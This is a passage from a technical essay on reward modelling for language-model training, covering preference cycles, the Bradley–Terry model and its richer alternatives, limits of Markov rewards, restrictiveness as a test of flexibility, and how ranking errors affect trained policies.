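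A separate reward model for each voter could reach 100% accuracy on that voter's choices. The accuracy ceiling for predicting one randomly chosen voter is 67%, and reaching it requires matching the majority on all three pairs. A single reward model for the group can match the majority on only two. It is right 67% of the time on those and 33% on the third, for an average of 56%, which is a third of the way from guessing (50%) to the ceiling.

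Liu and colleagues also ask how often majority preferences should form a cycle. Three outputs have six possible rankings. When they drew the share of people holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They prove that the probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is drawn at random from a Luce model, in which outputs with larger weights tend to rank higher.

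This near-certainty is of limited importance. A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs, and a single cycle of three among them would lower the best possible accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks one output above another also follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so if the weights all differ, a large enough population will have no majority cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from polling a limited panel, so they are weak evidence of how often lasting preferences in a population are cyclic.

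### Tasks that unfold over time

So far each score has applied to a complete output, but in reinforcement learning an agent often receives a reward after every step. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. A Markov reward depends only on that state and action, not on what happened earlier. The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for slightly less. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising such a sum.

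In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of the paths an agent might take. For each, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that captures the task.

One of their examples works as follows, with invented details. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it turns on either a red or a green lamp. Its policy fixes one colour for each room. The designer wants the colours to differ, so red–green and green–red are acceptable, while red–red and green–green are not. The robot visits the rooms equally often whatever it does, so its total reward $V$ is a contribution $u$ from the lamp in the first room plus a contribution $w$ from the lamp in the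 second. This means that

$$V_{RG} + V_{GR} = (u_R + w_G) + (u_G + w_R) = V_{RR} + V_{GG}$$

If both acceptable policies had higher totals than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can express the task.

Either acceptable policy would be easy to specify on its own. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other action makes a single fixed policy optimal. The difficulty is in accepting both policies without also accepting combinations of them.

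A reward with memory solves the problem because it can reward the robot whenever the lamp differs from the last one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a second reward can also help. Suppose we count the green lamps, weighting each step 10% less than the one before. The total is 0 for a robot that never uses green, 10 for one that always does, and about 5 for one that uses it in a single room. Miura's solution accepts totals between 2 and 8, with one reward enforcing the lower limit and the other the upper limit.

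Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues defined tasks as random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an efficient algorithm to check whether any Markov reward could express each one. In nearly every setting, at least some tasks had no such reward. Tasks were harder to express when their acceptable policies differed more from one another.

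Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give exact conditions for the reward hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Four of them are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Any two prospects must be comparable. Preferences must not be cyclic. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, must not change which is better. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it. A goal that meets these four conditions can be written as a reward that depends on the whole history.

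A Markov reward also requires that adding the same first step to two histories scale the difference in their value by a fixed factor that is never negative. The robot's task breaks this rule because green is better in the second room after a red lamp in the first, but red is better after a green lamp. A reward model that takes a chatbot's complete answer as input has the whole history, so this problem doesn't arise within a single answer.

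Some philosophers would reject the requirement that any two prospects be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values, which some people believe justice and mercy to be.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to three groups of practical tasks and finds that Markov rewards can express almost none of these tasks.

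A single reward can replace several objectives only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the goal is instead to make the lowest average score as high as possible. One policy scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores the reverse, so the lowest score of each is 0. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 5 on both objectives, which is better than either policy alone. No single reward can rank the coin toss above both policies, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of the policies it mixes.

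A limit on how often something may happen causes a similar problem. Suppose the goal is to be as helpful as possible while giving harmful answers at most 1% of the time. Policy A gives no harmful answers, and policy B is more helpful but gives 2%, so A is better. If a coin toss decides whether A or B answers each question, the mixture gives 1% harmful answers, which is allowed, and is more helpful than A, so it is better than A. But if A has a higher expected score than B, it also has a higher expected score than any mixture of the two. Bowling and colleagues trace this problem to the axiom about mixing, so letting the score depend on the whole history doesn't solve it.

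A risk-averse designer might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A score for the whole history can express this preference by taking the square root of the total, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. Whether a gamble is worthwhile can then depend on how much the agent has already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation for every possible path, at least with a discount factor of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases.

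Modal tasks depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. In a known environment, the designer can list the states that allow a return and reward the robot for staying in them. But the list changes with the environment, so no single Markov reward expresses the task in every environment.

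| Goal | Markov reward | Score for the whole history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow one particular fixed policy | yes | yes |
| Use different lamps in two rooms | no | yes |
| Avoid risk | generally no | yes |
| Always be able to return | only for a known environment | only for a known environment |
| Make the worst average result as good as possible | generally no | generally no |
| Keep harmful answers below a set share | generally no | generally no |

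Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the goal's entire ordering of policies. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. A reward that falls short of this standard could often be enough for a designer who needs only one good policy. For example, a large enough penalty for each harmful answer would keep an optimal policy within the limit on harmful answers, though it might make the policy less helpful.

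### The case for modelling preferences directly

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the score with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one output to the other. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit a ranking, so it can represent the three-voter cycle exactly. It also estimates each pair separately, so with enough data its predictions don't depend on how often each output appeared in training.

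Without scores to maximise, training needs another target. Munos and colleagues use a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-voter example, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, but a policy that gives each output a third of the time doesn't lose to any other policy.

In a variation on their example, suppose 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to data in which the three outputs appear equally often scores A slightly above B and C, so a policy that maximises the score always gives A. If the group that prefers B to A became slightly larger than the others, the policy would always give B. The equilibrium policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and these shares change by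 only a few percentage points when the group sizes change slightly.

Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when preferences between outputs do not. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the outputs are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. Policy P draws 2, 4 or 9 at random, policy Q draws 1, 6 or 8, and policy R draws 3, 5 or 7. P beats Q in five of the nine possible pairings, Q beats R in five, and R beats P in five. If each number is its own score, the scores predict every comparison between outputs correctly. But all three policies have an average score of 5, so the averages don't show that each policy loses to one of the others in most pairings.

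*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses voting theory to make a similar recommendation, that training should aim for a distribution over outputs, because a cycle can leave no output that beats all the others. Cycles lower in the ranking matter less. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three outputs form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them. The equilibrium is to give the fourth output every time, and a score could also rank it first.

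Ranking 32 outputs by direct comparison takes 496 pairwise judgements instead of 32 scores. The General Preference Model of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) needs less computation because it computes one list of numbers for each output and combines two lists to predict a preference. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues show that this form also has limits. In its smallest version, each output is a point on a circle and beats any output less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, but no fourth point can beat all three, because they never fit within one half-turn. Longer lists solve this case, but for any fixed length, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with an output that beats all its members. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the model.

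### Are cycles worth representing?

This extra flexibility has little value if cycles are rare or mostly mistakes. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Most reward-model datasets can't resolve this debate, because they compare each output with only one other, and a cycle requires at least three comparisons among the same outputs.

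Researchers have often constructed cycles instead of observing them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changed which quality decided the preference from one pair to the next. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters in comparisons between language models. It searched every combination of three measures and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. Conflicting criteria can evidently produce cycles, but neither result shows how often human raters produce them.

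Hu and colleagues treat cycles as errors. They asked language models to compare ten responses to the same problem, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced at least one cycle on 64% of coding problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, and one cyclic group is enough for a problem to count, so these percentages can be high even if few groups are cyclic. The tasks have correct answers, so there is little reason to preserve a cycle. Removing cycles from one large model's judgements raised the share of coding problems for which it selected a correct response from 61% to 69%. The gain on the other benchmarks was at most about one point.

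Human choices can be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not simply average it out.

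But some cycles reflect several consistent points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that apparently incoherent choices by a language model can come from a mixture of competing orderings, each of them consistent. The three voters are the human equivalent. Deleting one comparison would let a score fit the rest, but it would overrule two of the three voters on that pair. A group of reward models, like those Halpern and colleagues train, does not have to delete the comparison, because its majority vote can be cyclic.

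Whether a reward model should represent a preference cycle depends on what caused the cycle. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal involves cyclic preferences, and that people's irrational behaviour doesn't change what they are trying to achieve. If the cycle comes from careless clicks, a reward model that cannot reproduce it may still represent the intended objective perfectly, while a more flexible model might learn the mistakes.

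### Why a larger network does not help

The two-thirds bound applies to any function that gives each output one number, so it holds for reward models of any size. Network size affects which scores a model can compute. A small network might be unable to distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, even though a score that separates them exists, and a larger network might succeed. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size, but all their models gave each output one number.

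Conversely, a tiny preference model that takes both outputs as input can represent the three-voter cycle but still fail to recognise a valid proof. Making it larger might help with the proof, whereas an ordinary reward model of any size would still get one comparison in the cycle wrong.

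## What accuracy can reveal about expressiveness

A form of reward model that cannot represent some of people's preferences should make mistakes that a richer form avoids. One can test this by training both forms on the same comparisons and measuring their held-out accuracy. If the richer form predicts better, the simpler one appears to leave out preferences that people actually have.

That conclusion depends on three conditions. The gain must come from the model's form, not from more data, a better base network or a training setup that suits one model. The test set must contain preferences that the simpler form cannot represent. Those preferences must reflect the intended objective, not just annotators' habits.

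### How large a gain to expect

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. A score can side with the majority in only two of the three comparisons, so the best score matches a randomly chosen person

$$\frac{60\% + 60\% + 40\%}{3} = 53.3\%$$

of the time. A model that can represent the cycle reaches the accuracy ceiling of 60%. If 5% of test comparisons lie in such cycles, and the two models do equally well on the rest, the difference over the whole test is 5% of 6.7 points, or a third of a point.

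A gap that small is hard to detect. The two models would disagree on only one comparison in 60. Even if they agreed on everything else, it would take about 6,000 test comparisons for the gap to reach two standard errors. Separately trained models also disagree for unrelated reasons, and if they disagreed on 10% of comparisons, it would take about 36,000. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. So if a richer model gains several points on one of these tests, either cycles are very common or something else explains the gain.

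### Data with known cycles

The General Preference Model of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suits this test because it includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. In its smallest version, the model gives each output two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$s = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2$$

for a pair of outputs. The logistic function turns $s$ into the probability that people prefer output 1. If $b$ is 1 for every output, then $s = a_1 - a_2$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If $b$ can vary, the model can also represent cycles, such as one in which each of three outputs beats the next 70% of the time. Longer lists add together several terms of this kind. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that lists of eight numbers can reproduce any pattern of preferences among eight outputs, and that longer lists can do the same for larger sets.

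The researchers tested the model on four small datasets of 216 to 363 instances each, made up entirely of the cycles they had constructed from quality ratings. Both forms used the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma as their base network.

| Qualities that form the cycle | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
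| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Three of the Bradley–Terry model's four results are close to two-thirds, the highest accuracy possible on complete cycles of three when each response gets a single score, although the paper describes the model as behaving like a random guess. By that standard, the form of the model explains 33 points of each gap, and training explains the other 4 to 17. The test also reused responses from the training data in different pairs, after the models had trained on that data for 50 passes. The experiment confirms that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when they are present, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data contain them.

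Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their hybrid model, which adds an ordinary score $r$ to the General Preference Model:

$$s = (r_1 - r_2) + (a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2)$$

In their data, one response beats three others that form a cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, when they got its three comparisons right and the three within the cycle right half the time. Accuracy then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per output, and its final accuracy was higher. A General Preference Model with two numbers per output never learned the cycle. No ordinary score could have exceeded 83% on these data.

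Accuracy is evidence about expressiveness in these experiments because the researchers knew which preferences the data contained and which of them each form could represent. With ordinary preference data, researchers know neither.

### Gains that come from training

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also reports that the General Preference Model was more accurate on RewardBench than the Bradley–Terry model after training on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. With Gemma as the base network, the version with two numbers per output scored 5.5 points higher. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model on a version of the same data, using the same setup for each.

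| Base network | Experiment | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, two numbers | Hybrid, two numbers and a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | original | 74.9 | 80.3 | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | retrained | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | original | 90.6 | 91.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | retrained | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

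With Gemma, the General Preference Model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrank from 5.5 points in the original experiment to 1.2 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, almost entirely because the Bradley–Terry model improved. Its accuracy on chat rose from 67.3% to 81.6%, although its form had not changed. One likely reason is that the original experiment divided $s$ by 0.1 in the General Preference Model's loss, so that a difference of 0.1 counted as 1, but did not scale the Bradley–Terry loss. Huang and colleagues used the same factor for every model. Other details of the setup may have differed too, but most of the original advantage evidently did not come from expressiveness.

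Even the remaining 1.2 points could come from training details. The original General Preference Model normalised each output's list to length 1 and used an extra component to adjust the strength of preferences for each prompt. With two numbers per output, neither feature affects which patterns of winners and losers the model can represent, because the winner depends only on the angle between two points. Yet accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 81.8% across versions with and without them. Greater expressiveness did not always raise accuracy. Going from six numbers per output to eight lowered it from 82.3% to 81.0%, although the longer list can represent everything the shorter one can.

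### Tests that any score could pass

A model that scored every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would get everything right on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. So when a Bradley–Terry model makes a mistake on these tests, it is never because a score cannot represent the right answer.

A richer model could still help indirectly. Any cycles in the training data could distort a Bradley–Terry model's scores and so affect its predictions for other comparisons, while a richer model could represent the cycles separately. But higher test accuracy alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from this or from easier training.

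Huang and colleagues report the following accuracies on RewardBench 2.

| Form | Gemma, average | Gemma, ties | Llama, average | Llama, ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 37.3 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 55.3 | 38.2 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| General Preference Model, four numbers | 56.4 | 37.3 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| Hybrid, two numbers and a score | 57.6 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
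| Hybrid, four numbers and a score | 57.1 | 39.2 | 70.7 | 74.5 |

The hybrid has the highest average with both networks, but the margins are small. Each average has a sampling error of a little over one point, though the differences between models are somewhat more precise because all the models were tested on the same prompts. The researchers present the result on ties as evidence that the hybrid handles complex preferences well, but that domain has only 102 prompts, and with Llama the hybrid got 76 right and the Bradley–Terry model 75. The larger gains with Llama were in factuality and focus, where each prompt has a single correct answer and cycles are not involved. In mathematics, the smaller hybrid scored 4.4 points lower than the Bradley–Terry model.

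It is also unclear whether the hybrid's extra component learned cycles at all. The component represents purely cyclic preferences only if its lists average to zero across outputs. In one model trained on ordinary data, they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero given that each list, treated as a vector, has length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the component may therefore have captured part of the ordinary ranking.

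### Better prediction of the wrong thing

Even if a careful experiment found cycles in human choices and a richer model predicted them, the cycles could come from how annotators make decisions.

| Answer | Share of claims that are correct | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 300 words |
| B | 87% | 200 words |
| C | 84% | 100 words |

The annotators don't notice differences in correctness below 5 points, and when they see no difference, they choose the shorter answer. They therefore prefer B to A and C to B. But they notice the 6-point difference between A and C, so they prefer A to C, which completes a cycle.

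If the developers want the most accurate answer, the true reward ranks A first, B second and C third, which predicts only one of the three choices. The best possible score predicts two, and a model that can represent cycles predicts all three. Here, higher accuracy goes with a worse representation of the objective. Testing on more annotators would not reveal the problem, because they would share the same habit.

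Some preference models read two outputs one after the other, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that their predictions can depend on the order. If annotators choose the first of two equally good outputs 55% of the time, such a model can learn this bias and reach 55% accuracy on those pairs, while a model that scores each output separately is limited to 50%. The General Preference Model cannot learn the bias, because swapping the outputs only reverses the sign of $s$.

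Developers could look for these problems before adopting a richer form. They could show each pair in both orders, and they could show annotators their own cycles and ask whether they stand by their choices. If they do, the cycle is more likely to reflect something they value.

### What happened when the richer models trained policies

Training a policy with each form tests more directly whether the extra expressiveness is useful, although the result also depends on the training algorithm and the judge. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained policies with two algorithms, SPPO and GPO, which make a response more probable if it tends to beat other responses from the same policy. It then compared the policies with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of prompts on which a language model picks the better answer. The table gives win rates after the third and last round of training. The length-controlled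 rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Preference model's base network and algorithm | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, General Preference Model | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, General Preference Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
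| Llama, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

In 12 comparisons across three rounds, the General Preference Model always gave the higher raw win rate but gave the lower length-controlled rate in 10. Its policies wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in the last row. The researchers suggest that the model may score comprehensive answers higher. It may also have learned to favor length, and these results can't show which explanation is right.

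Huang and colleagues trained policies with SPPO and with their own variant, which changes the weights of the hybrid's two components over time. These are the results after three rounds, with a language model again choosing between answers. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts.

| Preference model and algorithm | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (Gemma / Llama) | Arena-Hard (Gemma / Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- |
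| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% |

With SPPO, the hybrid based on Gemma scored about 3 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. With the more accurate Llama models, the hybrid's advantage was less than a point on Arena-Hard and almost zero on AlpacaEval.

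The variant's weights suggest that cycles had little to do with its success. In round $t$, it multiplies the ordinary score by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the component meant for cycles by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The weights are 2 and 0 in the first round, so the cyclic component has no effect, and they are still 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. After the first round, the policies did better on AlpacaEval than those trained with equal weights, though the Gemma version did worse on Arena-Hard. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic component dominated, cut the final AlpacaEval result with Llama from 41.9% to 38.7%. The ordinary score therefore seems to account for most of the variant's success. Training it alongside the cyclic component may still have improved it, for example by letting that component absorb inconsistent choices.

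### When equal accuracy hides a difference

Two forms can have the same accuracy even when the simpler one is not expressive enough. This can happen when the test set has too few relevant cases, as the calculation with 5% of comparisons in cycles shows. It can also happen when the test covers every relevant pair, because accuracy doesn't measure how strong each preference is.

Suppose 73% of people prefer output A to output B, 73% prefer B to output C, and 62% prefer A to C. These preferences contain no cycle, so scores can rank the three outputs correctly. If all three pairs are equally common in training, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

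| Pair | People who prefer the first output | Bradley–Terry prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 73% | 62% |
| B or C | 73% | 62% |
| A or C | 62% | 73% |

The Bradley–Terry model picks the majority's choice for every pair, so no richer model can have higher accuracy. But it predicts the strongest preference for the pair on which people are most divided. A General Preference Model could match the percentages for all three pairs. Log loss would show the difference, since it is 0.637 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.610 for a model with the right percentages. The Bradley–Terry model's incorrect percentages could also affect policy-gradient training.

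Limited data can hide a difference too, because a richer model has more to estimate. Suppose a prompt has $K$ responses. A model that estimates each preference separately needs $K(K-1)/2$ probabilities, while a Bradley–Terry model needs only $K-1$ differences between scores. If preferences are fairly close to even and the comparisons are spread evenly over the pairs, the typical error due to limited data grows with the square root of the number of quantities to estimate. The ratio between the two models' errors is therefore

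$$\sqrt{\frac{K(K-1)/2}{K-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}$$

which is of order $\sqrt{K}$. For 32 responses, the unrestricted model has 496 probabilities to estimate instead of 31 differences, so its typical error is four times as large.

With ten comparisons per pair, or 4,960 in all, the unrestricted model's probabilities would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model's would be off by about 4 points if its form were correct. Suppose instead that its form is wrong, so that its probabilities would typically be off by 10 points even with unlimited data. Its total error with this much data would then be about 11 points, still smaller than the unrestricted model's. The unrestricted model has the smaller error only after about 11,600 comparisons, or 23 per pair.

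The disadvantage is smaller for real models than this calculation suggests, because what they learn from one response carries over to similar ones. The General Preference Model also avoids much of it by estimating a few numbers per response instead of one for every pair. Richer models may have other disadvantages. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give a heuristic argument that policies can exploit preference models more easily than reward models.

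Finally, two forms may be equally accurate because both miss the same thing, such as a goal about a whole collection of summaries rather than any single one.

### Could the model have fitted anything?

A good fit is stronger evidence for a model's form if that form would have fitted most other data badly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, turned this idea into a measure called restrictiveness. The method is to invent many patterns of behaviour, subject only to basic conditions such as people preferring more money to less, and to fit the model to each one. In a later version of the measure, restrictiveness is

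$$r = \frac{\text{average error of the model's best fit to the invented patterns}}{\text{average error of a simple baseline on the same patterns}}$$

A value of 0 means the model can fit every invented pattern perfectly, and a value of 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles. A version with only three adjustable parameters predicted real valuations of 50 lotteries almost as well as possible, but it also fitted invented valuations well, so its success on the real data is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. A model of how people play simple games, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, fitted most invented behaviour poorly and real behaviour much better. This suggests that the model had captured something specific about people.

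The same calculation is possible for reward models. Suppose the invented patterns choose a winner at random for every pair of outputs, and the error is the share of pairs that a model gets wrong. A baseline that always picks the longer output is wrong half the time on average. With three outputs, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, and the best score gets one of the three pairs wrong on each cycle. Its average error is therefore 1/12, and its restrictiveness is 1/12 divided by 1/2, or about 0.17. Restrictiveness is 0.21 with four outputs and approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows, because random choices among many outputs contain many cycles. A preference model with no restrictions has a restrictiveness of 0 for any number of outputs.

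Most preference datasets, however, have only two outputs per prompt. The restrictiveness of a score is then also 0, because every possible set of choices is consistent with some set of scores. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore be highly accurate on such data without providing evidence that people's preferences follow a ranking. Its accuracy does show that the network can recognise features in new text that predict people's choices.

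This method needs a description of everything the model could represent, which is rarely available for a language model. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) solve this by testing the whole procedure that produces the predictions. They generate examples from an invented rule, give them to the procedure and measure how far its predictions are from the rule. The result depends on the prompt, the tools and the amount of compute, so two systems built on the same language model can differ in restrictiveness.

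One study compared a language model that predicted lottery valuations directly with an agent that could write and run code. Both captured nearly the same share of the achievable improvement over a baseline, a measure called completeness. But the agent was much better at fitting invented rules, so its success is weaker evidence of how people value lotteries. A two-parameter version of prospect theory came close to both in completeness and ruled out many more possible patterns of valuation.

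In a second application, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated consumers choosing between products. Two richer models of choice fitted market shares better than a simple one, but they did not predict more accurately how demand would respond to a price change. A richer reward model could likewise match more of people's choices without better capturing the reasons behind them.

A measure like this is needed even with held-out testing. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) explains that held-out testing guards against overfitting but cannot distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the data are still used to choose which version of the theory to test. Einsiedler instead drew parameter values at random from the range that earlier researchers considered plausible. With these values, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, and expected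 utility theory, the standard model of rational choice, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting.

Neither *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* nor Huang and colleagues report restrictiveness for their models. Researchers could measure it by relabeling the training comparisons according to arbitrary invented preferences, retraining each form of model, and testing how well it predicts the choices those preferences imply on new pairs. If the richer form gained as much accuracy on invented preferences as on human ones, its advantage on human data would reflect general flexibility. A larger gain on human data would be better evidence that people's choices have the particular structure the richer form adds.

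## Why a perfect ranking does not settle the objective

A reward model that gets every comparison right can still be wrong about how much better one output is than another. Accuracy does not reflect this error because it depends only on which output in each pair scores higher. A more expressive form of reward model would not fix this, since an ordinary score can already represent how much better one output is.

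Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs.

| Output | True reward | Reward model's score | Starting policy's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Best | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst outputs averages 0.5 under both the true reward and the reward model. A policy that always gives the middle output scores 0.9 under the true reward but 0.1 under the reward model, so the reward model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

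A policy assigns probabilities to outputs, so choosing between policies means choosing between gambles like these. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that two sets of scores agree about every gamble only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. No such conversion turns the true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 into the reward model's scores of 0, 0.1 and 1. Comparisons between gambles would reveal the difference. Under the true reward, the middle output is as good as a 90% chance of the best output and a 10% chance of the worst, while under the model's scores it is only as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of the worst.

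### The cost under a drift penalty

In policy-gradient training, the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the middle output's unnormalised weight is $0.4 \times e^{1.8} = 2.42$ under the true reward but $0.4 \times e^{0.2} = 0.49$ under the reward model.

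| | Starting policy | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst output | 50% | 14% | 29% |
| Middle output | 40% | 66% | 28% |
| Best output | 10% | 20% | 43% |
| Average true reward | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Policy regret is the true reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the true reward. Here it is about 0.11, a third of the available improvement. The reward model's policy also moved further from the starting point than the policy optimised for the true reward (a KL divergence of 0.37 against 0.30), so its penalty was larger even though it gained less true reward.

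With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the reward model's policy gives the best output almost every time and averages nearly 1.00 in true reward. The policy trained on the true reward averages only 0.94, because the best output's reward is just 0.1 higher than the middle output's, which doesn't justify much extra drift. After subtracting the penalty, the policy trained on the true reward still scores higher, 0.86 to 0.77. As the penalty approaches zero, both policies converge on always giving the best output.

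### When the order is enough

If a reward model ranks every output for a single prompt correctly, this kind of training cannot lower the average true reward on that prompt, because the formula always shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores. Errors in the size of the score differences only reduce the gain.

In best-of-$n$ selection, two reward models with the same ranking select the same output from any sample. If the starting policy above draws four outputs, there is a 34% chance that at least one is the best output and a 6% chance that all four are the worst. Selecting with either the true reward or the reward model gives an average true reward of 0.88.

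But the condition requires the ranking to be right for every output the policy might produce, and a perfect result on a finite test set doesn't establish that.

### Trading one prompt against another

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore traded off some prompts against others, and the comparisons contained no information about which trade-offs were worthwhile.

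Their illustration compares two language models, A and B, on three prompts. On the first, A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. B's answers to the other two are slightly better, by 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 in total. A reward model that scored the better answer to each prompt 1 point higher would rank all three pairs correctly but still favour B, the worse language model, in total.

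Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the order of outputs can always find the most preferred policy, however many comparisons it has. Two different true rewards can produce identical comparisons but have different best policies, so any such method must fail on at least one of them. This is a worst-case result, and order is enough to identify the best available policy if that policy is better than the others on every prompt.

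### What choice frequencies reveal

The proof applies to data that record only which output is better. The Bradley–Terry model gets strength from a different source, which is how often people choose each output. If a share $p$ of choices favour output 1, rearranging the formula gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

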